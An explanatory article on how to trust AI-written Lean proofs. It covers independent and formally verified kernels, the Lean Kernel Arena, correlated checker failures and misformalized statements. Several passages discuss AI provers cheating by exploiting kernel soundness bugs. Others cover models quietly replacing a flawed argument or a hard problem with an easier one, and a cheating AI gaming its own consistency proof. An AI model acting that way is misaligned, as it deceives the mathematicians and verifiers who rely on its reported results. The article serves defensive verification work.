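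A deceiver who uses a bug to get a false proof accepted can still be caught later, because the proof stays on file and fails once someone fixes the bug and checks the proof again. Spectacular claims attract people who will do that. The Collatz disproof lasted three days, but a false lemma in a project that nobody reads could last much longer.

*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a $256 bet on this question between its authors, Max and Thomas. Max bets that by September 2027 somebody will post a flawed AI-written Lean proof that passes comparator, and that the flaw will take at least 48 hours to find even though at least two experienced Lean programmers discuss the proof. Both soundness bugs and subtly wrong statements count. Max expects companies to train models on Lean proofs and some of those models to learn to cheat.

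Thomas, who reviews Lean metaprograms for a living, expects more soundness bugs and more cheating but bets against Max. He argues that another kind of check will usually catch an exploit that gets past one kernel. For example, if someone writes the bad definition from the Collatz proof back out as ordinary source code, Lean rejects it before it reaches the kernel, and a program could run that test on every definition in a file. He is less comfortable about size, because people can audit a short proof by hand but would struggle to find a small exploit inside 100 million lines of AI-written code.

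## What do independent and formally verified kernels add?

A reader who doesn't want to rely only on Lean's official kernel can run the same proof through another one. Lean's releases have come with four extra kernels since October 2026, and volunteers have written many more. If two kernels have different bugs, a false proof has to get past both. A verified kernel gives a stronger guarantee because it comes with a machine-checked proof that it accepts only valid proofs.

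### How a proof leaves Lean

The program lean4export writes a Lean theorem and everything it depends on to a file in the kernel's core language. For `even_plus_even`, the file would contain the natural numbers, addition, multiplication, `IsEven`, the lemma `Nat.mul_add` with its proof, and finally the theorem with its proof term. Another kernel reads the file from the top and accepts each item only if it type-checks using only the items before it.

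These export files are large because the core language leaves nothing out. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* lists the complete Mathlib export at 5.9 gigabytes and 112.1 million lines, or about 45 lines for every line of Mathlib's source code.

Nobody has to trust the exporter. If it garbles a proof, the other kernel will almost certainly reject the file, but if it garbles a statement, the kernel may accept the file after checking a different theorem. *Export format*, a chapter of ammkrn's guide, explains that external checkers therefore print, in readable notation, the statements they have checked. The reader compares that printout with the theorem they wanted.

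### Nanoda, lean4lean and the Arena

Nanoda is the main external checker for Lean. Chris Bailey, who also wrote the guide under the name ammkrn, wrote it in Rust and announced the Lean 4 version in January 2024 (Zulip Chat Archive, 2024). Users can give nanoda a list of permitted axioms.

Mario Carneiro's kernel, lean4lean, is written in Lean. He concedes there are reasons not to use Lean for a truly independent checker. For example, a bug in Lean's compiler could affect both lean4lean and the official kernel, which uses the same runtime. But Lean is also a language for proofs, so someone can prove in Lean that a kernel written in Lean is correct. Carneiro has worked on that proof for years. On 3 December 2026 Breitner relayed rumours that AI had finished the underlying theory, though nobody had published it.

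Joachim Breitner and other Lean developers run the Lean Kernel Arena, a public website that tests checkers against each other. When it started in January 2026, Breitner called it "a nice safe walled garden" in the Zulip Chat Archive (2026), because a checker there only has to decide whether an exported proof is good or bad. By late November the Arena had 36 checkers, in languages that include Haskell, Fortran, COBOL and the typesetting language TeX. Each checker runs on 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones and 30 corner cases where either answer is acceptable. A checker may decline a test that uses a feature it doesn't support. The ranking treats accepting an invalid proof as the worst mistake.

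These are the results for the official kernel and the four others that come with Lean:

| Kernel | Language | 97 invalid proofs | 150 valid proofs | Processor time for Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | C++ | Rejected all | Accepted all | 33.7 min |
| nanoda | Rust | Rejected all | Accepted 148, declined 2 | 16.0 min |
| lean4lean | Lean | Rejected all | Accepted 143, rejected 7 | 40.3 min |
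| con-leche | Lean | Rejected 94, declined 3 | Accepted 144, declined 6 | 17.0 min |
| con-ron | Rust | Rejected 94, declined 3 | Accepted 144, declined 6 | 9.6 min |

The Arena calculates the times from the number of instructions each kernel executes, so they don't reflect the time saved by running several threads. The fastest checker, nano-lean, takes 63 seconds.

A perfect score is better evidence about known bugs than about undiscovered ones. The developers add tests for bugs that people have already found, as they did after the false Collatz proof, so the current official kernel passes all of them.

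### Is the chance of a false proof one in a million?

Suppose each of two kernels wrongly accepts one false proof in a thousand. Out of a million false proofs, the first kernel accepts 1,000. If the second kernel's mistakes have nothing to do with the first's, it accepts one in a thousand of those, which leaves a single false proof. The chance that both accept is then

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

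The second factor should be the chance that the second kernel accepts a false proof *given that the first one accepted it*. This equals 1/1,000 only if the kernels fail independently, and they often don't.

The simplest reason is shared code. Carneiro ported lean4lean's handling of inductive types from the official kernel, including the bug behind the false Collatz proof. For proofs that exploited this bug, the second factor was close to 1. Some of the Arena's 36 checkers also share code or a design. For example, kefir and kefir-wasm are built from the same version of one program. An older entry, described in Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"*, is a modified copy of nanoda.

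Kernels can also fail together when their authors share nothing, because some parts of the job are hard for everyone. Imagine that one false proof in a hundred involves a difficult feature, and that each kernel wrongly accepts a tenth of those and no others. Each kernel still accepts one false proof in a thousand overall. But both accept a given proof with probability

1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/10,000,

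which is a hundred times the figure for independent kernels. Neither author copied anything from the other.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified missile-defence problem, and Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million inputs. The programs were quite reliable, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, roughly ten times as often as independence would predict, and on a few inputs eight failed at once. Some students had made similar mistakes in the same awkward parts of the problem's geometry.

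The Arena's results show the same pattern. Nine of its checkers accept at least one invalid proof, and they make 29 such mistakes in total. Five tests of nested inductive types, the feature behind the Collatz bug, account for 16 of the 29. Six of the nine checkers accept the same invalid proof, `rec-rule-proof-irrel-nested`. Judging by their names, two pairs among the six probably share code, but even then four separate programs accept it.

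One of the six is written in Vow, a new language designed for AI agents. It accepts two of the invalid proofs, although Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes it as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts".

These averages are nearly irrelevant against an attacker, who needs only one file that both kernels wrongly accept, however rare such files are. But finding one bug in each kernel may not be enough, because both kernels must accept every step, and a step that exploits a bug in one will normally fail in the other. The false Collatz proof succeeded only because its two bugs could be exploited together.

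A reader can make the attack harder by using a kernel that the attacker didn't expect. This works even after publication, since anyone can run a kernel written later on the exported proof.

### Has a second kernel ever caught anything?

On 30 July 2026, two days after Kiran Gopinathan reported the Collatz bug, Paulson wrote that he was "not aware of a single instance" in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that the main kernel had missed. He compared storing proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere. The strain of towing makes the main car break down, and then the spare doesn't work either. He blames such failures on the complicated kernels of systems that store proofs.

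De Moura in effect replied two days later in his postmortem. He argues that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the attack needed two distinct bugs, but that users need current versions of both kernels. He also points to nanoda's success against Daniel Selsam's first six finds.

The two men mean somewhat different things by catching an error. People and AI systems found all seven of that summer's soundness bugs by attacking the official kernel, and nanoda's rejections came afterwards. So Paulson's remark may still be literally true of how people discover bugs. But someone who receives a stranger's proof mostly wants to know whether a second kernel would block a false one, and the record on that is fairly good.

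An up-to-date nanoda missed only one of the four bugs that survive export, and Lean's developers believe that lean4lean didn't have that one. Lean4lean shared the Collatz bug, but an up-to-date nanoda would have blocked the proof that used it. If the developers are right about lean4lean, a reader would have been safe from all four bugs only by running current versions of both checkers.

One miss in four is the best available estimate of the second factor in the calculation, though the sample is very small. If the official kernel accepts one false proof in a thousand and nanoda accepts a quarter of those, both accept one in 4,000, which is better than one kernel alone but still far from one in a million.

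Paulson's remark also leaves out how few chances a second checker had to catch an error before 2026, at least in Lean. A second checker can catch a kernel error only if a proof exploits it, and Carneiro says that nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its entire release history.

Paulson has a stronger case about the resources that external checking requires. De Moura admits that the current way of using external kernels doesn't scale to the largest projects. One Lean repository already has more than 50 million lines, and people are proposing libraries of over a billion. He wants a more compact export format and checkers that recheck only what has changed. Paulson recommends using HOL Light or HOL4, whose kernels are much simpler. That is good advice for someone starting a new project, but it doesn't help a reader who has received a proof in Lean.

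### Con-leche, a kernel with a consistency proof

If every kernel can have bugs, adding more kernels makes an attack harder but not impossible. Breitner wanted a checker whose "ok" people could rely on. Carneiro's proof for lean4lean was unfinished, so on 30 July 2026 Breitner asked Claude to build a less ambitious checker, a modified version of nanoda that would justify each step in a simple system of set theory. If it simplified an expression e to e′, it also had to prove that both stood for the same set.

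After a few weeks this checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but it was too slow to be practical. It had to carry long set-theoretic statements with every expression, and it often had to repeat type checks to get the facts its proofs needed. Breitner calls this extra work a "certification tax". A checker with a general proof of correctness avoids it, because the proof covers all its steps in advance.

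The attempt produced a useful tool, which he announced on 17 August. It rebuilds any Lean inductive type, including nested ones, from five basic types, and proves that the result behaves as it should. Paulson recommends a similar approach, deriving complicated features from simple ones instead of adding them to the kernel.

Claude wrote the next kernel, con-leche, in Lean and also wrote the proof that it is consistent, under what de Moura calls "heavy supervision" by Breitner. The theorem is that every environment con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. An environment is the full list of definitions, axioms and theorems that a kernel has accepted. A model assigns a set to each type and a member of that set to each term of the type, following Carneiro's earlier interpretation of Lean.

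Since `False` becomes the empty set in such a model, con-leche can never accept a proof of it. The theorem also limits which axioms con-leche can allow. No model makes every number even, so con-leche can't accept a file containing the axiom `all_even`.

The theorem assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent. This set theory is the same extension of ZFC that Bresolin and Mamino compare with Lean's logic. Given that assumption, con-leche's proof rules out programming mistakes in the checking algorithm, where all seven of the summer's kernel bugs were.

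Although con-leche is formally verified, it is faster than the official kernel. In October it needed 0.69 times as many instructions to check Mathlib, and the version in the Arena in late November needed about half as many as the official kernel.

Somebody also has to keep the proof up to date. Lean's developers are simplifying the logic that kernels implement, and Breitner is making the same changes in con-leche and repairing its proof to match.

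### Con-ron and the problem of trusting a compiler

Con-leche's theorem is about its Lean source code, so it doesn't rule out errors in Lean's compiler, runtime or library for large numbers, such as the memory bug that Selsam found in the runtime.

Con-ron, a Rust translation of con-leche, guards against this. Breitner used AI to produce the translation, then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that it follows con-leche's checking algorithm. Con-ron runs without Lean's compiler or runtime. De Moura thinks it very unlikely that the Rust compiler has the same bug as Lean's, so a reader who runs both kernels has good protection against errors of this kind. That reader still relies on Aeneas to represent Rust code correctly. Running con-ron also adds no protection if con-leche's theorem is wrong, because con-ron's guarantee depends on that theorem.

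A compiler might also be malicious. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson described a C compiler that adds a secret password to the login program when compiling it. When it compiles its own source code, it inserts the same trick into the new compiler. The programmer can then delete the malicious code from the compiler's source, and anyone who reads the source of either program will find nothing wrong.

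A corrupted Lean compiler could likewise build a con-leche program that accepts one particular false proof. Con-leche's consistency proof would still be correct, because it concerns the source code. Con-ron and nanoda would be unaffected unless somebody had also corrupted the Rust compiler. David A. Wheeler proposed a related defence in 2005. It compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the output with the suspect compiler's executable.

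The two compilers may not be fully separate, because the C compiler that Lean's releases have included and the Rust compiler both use the LLVM code generator. A very cautious reader could add checkers from the Arena that avoid LLVM, such as con-agua, which is listed as written in x86-64 assembly, a language so close to machine code that it needs no ordinary compiler. No collection of programs removes Thompson's problem completely, since they all run on some processor. But an attacker would have to corrupt several toolchains unnoticed and make each one recognize the right checkers, possibly including ones not yet written.

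### Lean's own kernel checks con-leche's proof

The official Lean kernel checks the proof that con-leche is consistent. This looks circular, because con-leche exists partly because people had found bugs in the official kernel. Claude also wrote the consistency proof, so the proof comes from an untrusted author.

The circularity would do harm only if Con-leche had a bug that let it accept false proofs and the official kernel also accepted Con-leche's consistency proof, which would then be false. An honest attempt at the consistency proof would be very unlikely to trigger a bug in the official kernel, but an AI system that cheated could trigger one on purpose.

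Readers can test for that with other kernels. The Arena's tests include a 669-megabyte export named con-leche, which presumably contains the project and its proof. Nanoda and lean4lean both accept it. Con-leche accepts it too, which suggests that it can handle large proofs but adds little evidence that it is sound, since a faulty checker might well accept a faulty proof about itself.

This arrangement has an advantage over checking each new theorem with several ordinary kernels. The consistency proof is public, and someone who wants to slip a false theorem past con-leche can't alter it to suit that theorem. People can spend months checking the consistency proof for one version of con-leche with every kernel they have, and the result then supports every proof that version accepts.

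Somebody must also read the statement being proved. If Claude had defined "accepts" or "has a model" wrongly, every kernel could accept the proof and con-leche could still be unsound. The definitions are much shorter than the proof, but the reader must know both Lean and set theory.

### Candle

Paulson calls Candle, a verified version of HOL Light, "the ultimate" choice for someone who cares mainly about soundness. Its developers, including Ramana Kumar, wrote it in CakeML, a version of the language ML whose compiler has a machine-checked proof of correctness. The guarantee therefore covers the machine code that runs, while con-leche's ends at its Lean source. The compiler's proof is meant to exclude bugs and tricks in the compiler, but the developers still have to assume that the processor matches their mathematical description of it.

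Candle also depends on another proof assistant, because its developers verified it in HOL4. They too assume a set theory strong enough to give Candle's logic a model. That logic is simpler than Lean's, which makes the verification easier.

Candle gives a stronger guarantee than con-leche. But it checks proofs in HOL Light's logic and can't read a Lean export, so it can't recheck Mathlib or most of the AI-written proofs of 2026. De Moura says Lean's developers want to verify parts of their compiler, which would bring con-leche's guarantee closer to Candle's.

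### Rechecking the Riemann Hypothesis

The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released on 20 November 2026 was the first big public test of these kernels. According to Sutherland's log from that day, all 175,187 files compiled without errors, and a tool that replays compiled files through the official kernel accepted every one. Nanoda and con-leche both accepted the exported proof, which contains 1,468,418 declarations.

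Lean4lean checked the compiled files one at a time and accepted them all, though five passed only after Sutherland raised its limit on the number of calculation steps. The official kernel, which uses only one thread, was still checking the export when he last updated the page that evening.

The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean declined the proof because they didn't support one of its inductive types. Declining is the safe response to a feature that a kernel's correctness proof doesn't cover, but it doesn't tell the reader whether the submitted proof is correct. A newer version of con-leche supported the type. By the next day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities, the official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several checkers by outside programmers had all accepted the export. Dozens of people had also compiled the project themselves and produced the same export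 file.

The communities' statement gives con-leche and con-ron a special role. Ordinary kernels all implement Lean's logic, so if that logic were inconsistent, they could all accept a false theorem while following its rules correctly. The two verified kernels also address this risk, because their guarantee is relative to set theory.

Claude was involved at almost every stage. Alpöge wrote the proof with Claude, Claude wrote con-leche and the consistency proof, and Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Someone who suspected the model of cheating might reasonably discount con-leche's result and Sutherland's log. They could still check the export file on their own machine with nanoda, which Bailey released for Lean 4 almost three years before the proof existed.

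## Does the formal statement say what people think it says?

In Xena, Kevin Buzzard shows how easy it is to misstate a famous theorem in Lean. This definition is equivalent to his example:

```lean
def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ n a b c : ℕ, n > 2 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

Someone might try to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as follows: for all natural numbers n, a, b and c, if n is greater than 2, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. This statement is false because Lean's natural numbers, written ℕ, include 0. If a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, both sides equal 0. Excluding only that case wouldn't fix the statement, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. The author has to require a, b and c to be positive. Lean compiles the definition even without this requirement, because a false statement can still be well-formed.

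A misformalization is a formal statement or definition that does not match what its author or reader intends. Buzzard's example is fairly harmless, because a sound kernel will reject every attempt to prove it, and the author will eventually ask why. A misformalization can also err in the other direction:

```lean
def FermatOrdered : Prop :=
  ∀ n a b c : ℕ, n > 2 → a ≥ b → b ≥ c → c > 0 →
    a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
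```

Mathematicians often assume an ordering of the variables to avoid treating the same case twice. Assuming a ≥ b would be fine here, because swapping a and b doesn't change the equation. But this author has also assumed that c is the smallest of the three. Then aⁿ is at least as large as cⁿ, and bⁿ is positive, so aⁿ + bⁿ is larger than cⁿ. A student could prove this in a few lines of Lean, and the kernel would be right to accept the proof, but the result has almost nothing to do with Fermat's Last Theorem.

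### Why a kernel can't catch the mistake

A kernel receives a statement and a proof term, but has no access to what the author meant. It treats the name `FermatsLastTheorem` as only a label, and it never receives comments explaining the intended meaning.

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that is asked to translate "there are infinitely many odd numbers" into Lean and writes "prime" instead of "odd". Both statements are true and have proofs, so Lean will not reveal the mistake.

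To detect a mismatch between a formal statement and its author's intention, a program would need the intention in a form it could compare with the statement. That would be a second formal statement, and somebody would have to judge whether it matched the intention. However many such layers people add, a person eventually has to read a formal statement and decide whether it means the right thing.

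### Types of misformalization

The table gives one small example of each common type.

| Error | What the author meant | What the author wrote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong quantifier | For every n, some prime is larger than n | For some n, some prime is larger than n | True and trivial, since 3 is larger than 2 |
| Edge case | Fermat's Last Theorem for positive numbers | The same claim for all natural numbers | False because of zero |
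| Contradictory hypotheses | Every prime above 2 is odd | Every prime equal to 4 is odd | True, because there is no such prime |
| Wrong definition | The sum of two even numbers is even | The same words, with a definition that makes every number even | True but worthless |
| Misleading notation | One half plus one half is 1 | `1 / 2 + 1 / 2 = 1` in the natural numbers | False, because Lean rounds `1 / 2` down to 0 |
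| Weaker theorem | Infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2 | Infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 246 | True, and known since 2014 |

The example of a prime equal to 4 comes from the slides of VIASM (2026), a short course in Hanoi. The contradiction is obvious in a table, but in a real theorem it may lie between two technical conditions twenty lines apart.

Misleading notation is common because a Lean function must return a value for every input. Lean's designers therefore had to choose values for expressions that are undefined in ordinary mathematics. In the natural numbers, for example, 2 − 3 is 0, and dividing any number by 0 also gives 0. These choices make proofs shorter, and experienced users know about them, but a mathematician reading Lean for the first time will probably assume that a minus sign has its usual meaning.

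Errors that make a formal statement false tend to come to light when someone tries to prove it, but those that make it too easy are more likely to survive because they make the proof easier. This is especially true when the same AI system writes both the statement and the proof. Jones (2026) warns in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs* that language models sometimes replace a problem with an easier one without proving the two equivalent. Jones prefers models that show their reasoning, because a user can then see how the model interpreted the question.

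### How common are wrong statements?

Most benchmarks for AI provers supply the formal statement and grade only the proof, as Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Compilation*. A high score is therefore no evidence that a model can write formal statements well. The supplied statements can also be wrong. In 2025 Azim Ospanov, Farzan Farnia and Roozbeh Yousefzadeh reviewed miniF2F, a standard collection of 488 competition problems, and found that the formal version differed from the ordinary-language version in more than half of them. They counted simplifications as well as errors, so the share of seriously wrong statements is presumably smaller.

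AI translation of whole books has gone worse. In the spring of 2026, Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who examined parts of the collection. Meta had reported formalizing 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry folder, where the reported figure was about 60%, and found that the AI had proved only the results already in Mathlib. These are forum comments on a small part of the collection, so they don't give an error rate for all 26 books, but they do show that every declaration in a translated book can be verified while the book's own theorems are missing.

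Collections of open problems pose a further difficulty. Hatfield (2026, *zero-trust AI benchmark*) tested Google's model Gemini 3 Flash on 297 unsolved problems from Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's collection of conjectures in Lean. Hatfield compiled each proof, rejected any that contained one of 19 forbidden words, such as `sorry`, and checked the axioms each proof used. One proof passed. In 178 seconds, the model had apparently solved Problem 24 from a list by the mathematician Ben Green.

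Paul Lezeau then pointed out that the theorem was a known, trivial upper bound, not Green's problem. The note above the Lean statement mentioned a reference for the bound, but somebody had mistakenly labelled the entry as open research. Hatfield withdrew the claim. Another user had recommended comparator, but it would not have helped because the wrong label was in the trusted file itself.

One mislabelled entry among the 297 was enough to make the test's only success spurious. This is a selection effect. Suppose a collection has 300 conjectures, and errors have made three of them easy. A prover that can solve those three and one real problem will report four successes, three of them worthless, even though 99% of the collection is fine. Readers should therefore be more suspicious of a solution when the real problems are harder.

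In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from Harmonic, proved a version of Erdős problem 124, which is about writing every sufficiently large number as a sum of distinct powers of certain bases. Paul Erdős had published the problem in more than one form. Aristotle solved a form in which 1 counts as a power of every base, which makes the sums much easier to build, and left the harder form open. The Lean statement also had "= 1" instead of "≥ 1" in a condition on the bases, so it covered fewer cases than the problem does. Boris Alexeev, who ran the system, noticed the error and had Aristotle prove the corrected version too.

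### How much does a reader have to read?

Buzzard says in Xena that any mathematician who knows Lean would spot the error in the two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem. That statement uses only natural numbers, powers and equality, which Mathlib defines and experts have checked. Other statements depend on definitions that nobody has checked, and to understand such a statement, a reader has to read all of the definitions underneath it.

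The Hodge conjecture is an extreme case. It is a Millennium Prize problem about which features of certain geometric shapes come from smaller shapes that polynomials can describe. In November 2026, Formal Conjectures had a pull request that stated the conjecture in Lean. Even without a proof, the statement relies on more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib, because Mathlib still lacks some of the concepts, such as the "cycle class map".

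The 5,600 lines of definitions behind the classification of finite simple groups belong to Tau Ceti, an AI-generated Lean library that the AI company Axiom used for its proof. The file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines from over 900 files, and these definitions are a small part of them. At a minute per line, reading just the definitions would take more than 90 hours, and a definition of an exotic group may take much longer per line.

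Buzzard says that by far the strongest evidence that the formal statement is correct is that Axiom's code proves it. The theorem is that every finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. If the AI had garbled the definition of one sporadic group, the real group would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem as stated would be false and the proof would fail.

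But the argument works in only one direction. If a garbled definition covered the right group and some others, the theorem would still be true and would be easier to prove. In the worst case, one entry on the list could accidentally include every finite simple group, which would make the theorem trivial. So a successful proof is good evidence that the list leaves nothing out, but it is no evidence against definitions that are too broad. Readers who can't check all 5,600 lines could reasonably concentrate on looking for those.

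The pull request for the Hodge conjecture contains only a statement, so readers don't have even this partial test.

### When the Lean code and the paper differ

Roughly 38 OpenAI papers have Lean code that leaves out the main theorem. One of them claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. According to Buzzard, the main theorem in its Lean file is instead Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which he calls an impressive achievement in itself. He suspects that OpenAI published before some of the formalizations were complete.

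Authors can prevent this confusion by listing what they have not proved. *Leray–Hopf weak existence in Lean* proves that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, always have solutions of a certain weak kind. It states on its front page that it does not claim the solutions are smooth or unique. A reader who knows that the famous open question was about smoothness can then tell that this project doesn't answer it.

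In September 2026, OpenAI announced an answer to the question of whether a smooth flow can "blow up", which, as Quanta Magazine describes it, means that some infinitesimally small part of the fluid begins to flow infinitely quickly. OpenAI describes two Lean theorems in *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the code that accompanies the proof. The first states that for every positive viscosity there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth external force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts forever. The second is a version for a fluid in a space that repeats periodically, without the condition on energy. These are options C and D in the Clay Mathematics Institute's official description of the problem, which Charles Fefferman wrote in 2000.

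Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that most experts wanted to know whether a fluid can blow up without any external force, whereas OpenAI's proof needs a very contrived one. Three mathematicians soon proved that the blow-up disappears without the force, so OpenAI's method can't be extended to that case. Luis Silvestre, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, considers the Clay problem settled but thinks the most important problem is still unsolved. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the published material narrows the original claim and that OpenAI will not claim the million-dollar prize.

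The Lean code follows the official wording, so none of this is an error in the code. The misunderstanding came from a difference between Fefferman's English text and the question that most specialists cared about, and even a perfect translation into Lean preserves that kind of difference.

### Is the written proof correct too?

Bastounis and colleagues raise a different objection to the Navier–Stokes result. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, but argue that it offers no assurance about the proof OpenAI wrote for people to read.

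They start with a small example, the claim that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. The model used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and returned a valid proof. Someone told only that "the proof has been checked in Lean" would think the wrong argument was right.

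This happens because people who ask for such translations usually fix the formal statement, then let an AI system revise its Lean proof until the kernel accepts it. Any valid proof counts as success, so when the original argument has an error, the system has to find a different argument.

Bastounis and colleagues identify two places in OpenAI's paper where the text and the Lean code differ. One is Lemma 8.6, which concerns the solution of a differential equation with a function F as its input. The paper bounds the solution's first m derivatives using the first m + 4 derivatives of F. The closest Lean theorem uses the first m + 5, so it is weaker.

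In this case a reader can check the paper's version by hand. If F has m + 4 derivatives and is written as a sum of waves with frequencies k, the size of each wave shrinks like |k|^−(m+4). Taking m derivatives of the solution multiplies each wave by up to |k|^m, and solving the equation adds at most one more factor of |k|, so the resulting waves shrink at least as fast as |k|^−3. The frequencies form a two-dimensional grid, where such a sum converges if the power is greater than 2. So four extra derivatives seem to be enough, and the Lean proof uses one more than it needs. This difference doesn't suggest a mistake in the paper.

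The other example is a bound on the effect of pressure, a step in the proof that two solutions must be equal. The Lean code has a different bound and a substantially different argument. OpenAI's paper cites a published theorem about operators called Riesz transforms. The Lean proof instead needs only a simpler fact about the same operators, and its bound has an extra term as a result. Bastounis and colleagues say only that the Lean proof doesn't confirm the paper's argument, not that the argument is wrong.

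That seems right, but its importance depends on what the reader wants. A reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true needs just the formal statement and a successful check, and can ignore the paper. OpenAI describes its code as formalizing the "results", which is a claim about theorems more than about arguments. Someone who wants to understand the proof, or to use Lemma 8.6 in other work, still has to check the text in the ordinary way. Kempe's argument for the four-colour theorem was wrong even though the theorem is true, and the later formal proof did not fix his argument.

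Bastounis and colleagues probably go too far when they say that the process may offer "no confidence" in the written argument. A wrong argument is more likely than a right one to reach a false conclusion, so learning that the conclusion is true should raise a reader's confidence in the argument a little. The increase may be very small for a long paper with many intermediate lemmas.

### Is faithful translation impossible in general?

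Bastounis and colleagues also make a much more general claim: faithful translation by AI is "harder than any computational problem". Their argument uses a textbook author who has a numbered list of all polynomials with whole-number coefficients. The author picks a polynomial p from the list and defines N as the least n for which the equation

p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. The author then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

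The remark is school algebra, but it makes sense only if N exists. Suppose p is x₁ + x₂ − n. For every n, the equation has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0. So no n lacks a solution, N doesn't exist, and neither does r. An AI system could nevertheless write this:

```lean
noncomputable def N : ℕ :=
  sInf {n | ∀ x y : ℕ, x + y ≠ n}

noncomputable def r : ℚ := 1 / (N + 1)

theorem square_r : (r + 1)^2 = r^2 + 2 * r + 1 := by ring
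```

Here `sInf` returns the least member of a set of natural numbers, or 0 by convention if the set is empty. Lean therefore sets N to 0 and r to 1, and accepts the theorem. The translation has silently turned a meaningless definition into a meaningful one.

A faithful translator would have to detect when N doesn't exist, and Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can always do so. The proof uses a theorem that Yuri Matiyasevich completed in 1970. It shows that for every program there is an equation of the kind above that has a solution for a given n exactly when the program eventually stops on input n. Nine unknowns are enough. So N exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input.

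The halting problem is to decide whether a program stops on a particular input, and no computer can solve it in general. Even a machine that could solve it would not always be able to tell whether a program stops on every input. It could test the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and if the program ran forever on one of them, the machine would eventually find it. But if the program stopped on every input, the machine would never finish testing. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no other method would work for every program. By adding more layers of "for every" and "there is" to the definition of N, they obtain an endless series of harder versions, which is what their slogan refers to.

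The theorem is correct but covers only a translator that must always either give a faithful translation or say that none is possible. It doesn't apply to a translator that may also answer "I can't tell whether a faithful translation exists". Similarly, no program can settle every question in arithmetic, but AI systems have still proved very hard theorems. The limit on translation applies to human translators too.

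A translator could also avoid deciding whether N exists by writing "there is a least such n, and with that n the identity holds". Bertrand Russell proposed this reading for phrases like "the present King of France" in 1905. Lean accepts the sentence as a statement whether or not N exists. If N doesn't exist, the statement is false and the attempt to prove it fails, which is how the author ought to learn about the problem. Bastounis and colleagues would presumably answer that the textbook's remark is meaningless rather than false, so no translation is faithful. But Russell's version would work well for a reader who wants to avoid being misled.

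A loop that revises a translation until Lean accepts it will drift towards whatever compiles, including statements that rely on default values like the one `sInf` supplies. This is a fault in the method, and people can address it.

### What can people do about it?

The obvious defence is for experts to read the statement. This works well for a famous conjecture that uses familiar concepts. By December 2025, Elliot Glazer thought that people had thoroughly scrutinized Mathlib's definition of the Riemann Hypothesis, and nearly a year later the Lean and Mathlib communities could rely on it. He said so in a discussion Rute started about proofs of unsolved problems, where Timothy Chow pointed out that an ordinary lemma in a new preprint is considerably harder to check. Even if the author is honest and helpful, an average referee will struggle to confirm that the Lean version matches the text.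 Glazer thought the best advice for such a referee was probably to consult a Lean expert.

Test lemmas make definitions easier to judge. For `IsEven`, an author could add two:

```lean
example : IsEven 4 := ⟨2, rfl⟩

example : ¬ IsEven 7 := by
  rintro ⟨m, hm⟩
  omega
```

Tests catch only the mistakes that somebody thought to test for. If the author had left out the 2, every number would be even and the test for 7 would fail. But if the author had written n = 4 * m, 4 would still be even, 7 would still not be, and the sum of two "even" numbers would still be "even". Both tests and the main theorem would have proofs, even though the definition excludes 2 and 6.

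In the same discussion, Joseph Myers distinguished between having enough supporting lemmas to be confident that a definition means the right thing and having enough to use it conveniently in big proofs. Yaël Dillies said that Google DeepMind was more or less paying for this kind of work on definitions that many Erdős problems use, such as those of random and planar graphs.

Hypotheses need a separate test, such as an example that satisfies all of them at once, which cannot exist if they contradict each other. This test would expose the contradictory assumption that a prime equals 4, but not the flaw in `FermatOrdered`, because a = b = c = 1 and n = 3 satisfy every condition. A better warning sign for that statement is how easy it is to prove. If a weak prover solves a famous problem in minutes, the formal statement is probably wrong. Hatfield, for example, had wondered how Gemini 3 Flash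 could have solved one of Green's problems.

A stronger defence is to have two people write the definition separately and then prove the versions equivalent:

```lean
example (n : Nat) : IsEven n ↔ n % 2 = 0 := by
  constructor
  · rintro ⟨m, hm⟩
    omega
  · intro h
    exact ⟨n / 2, by omega⟩
```

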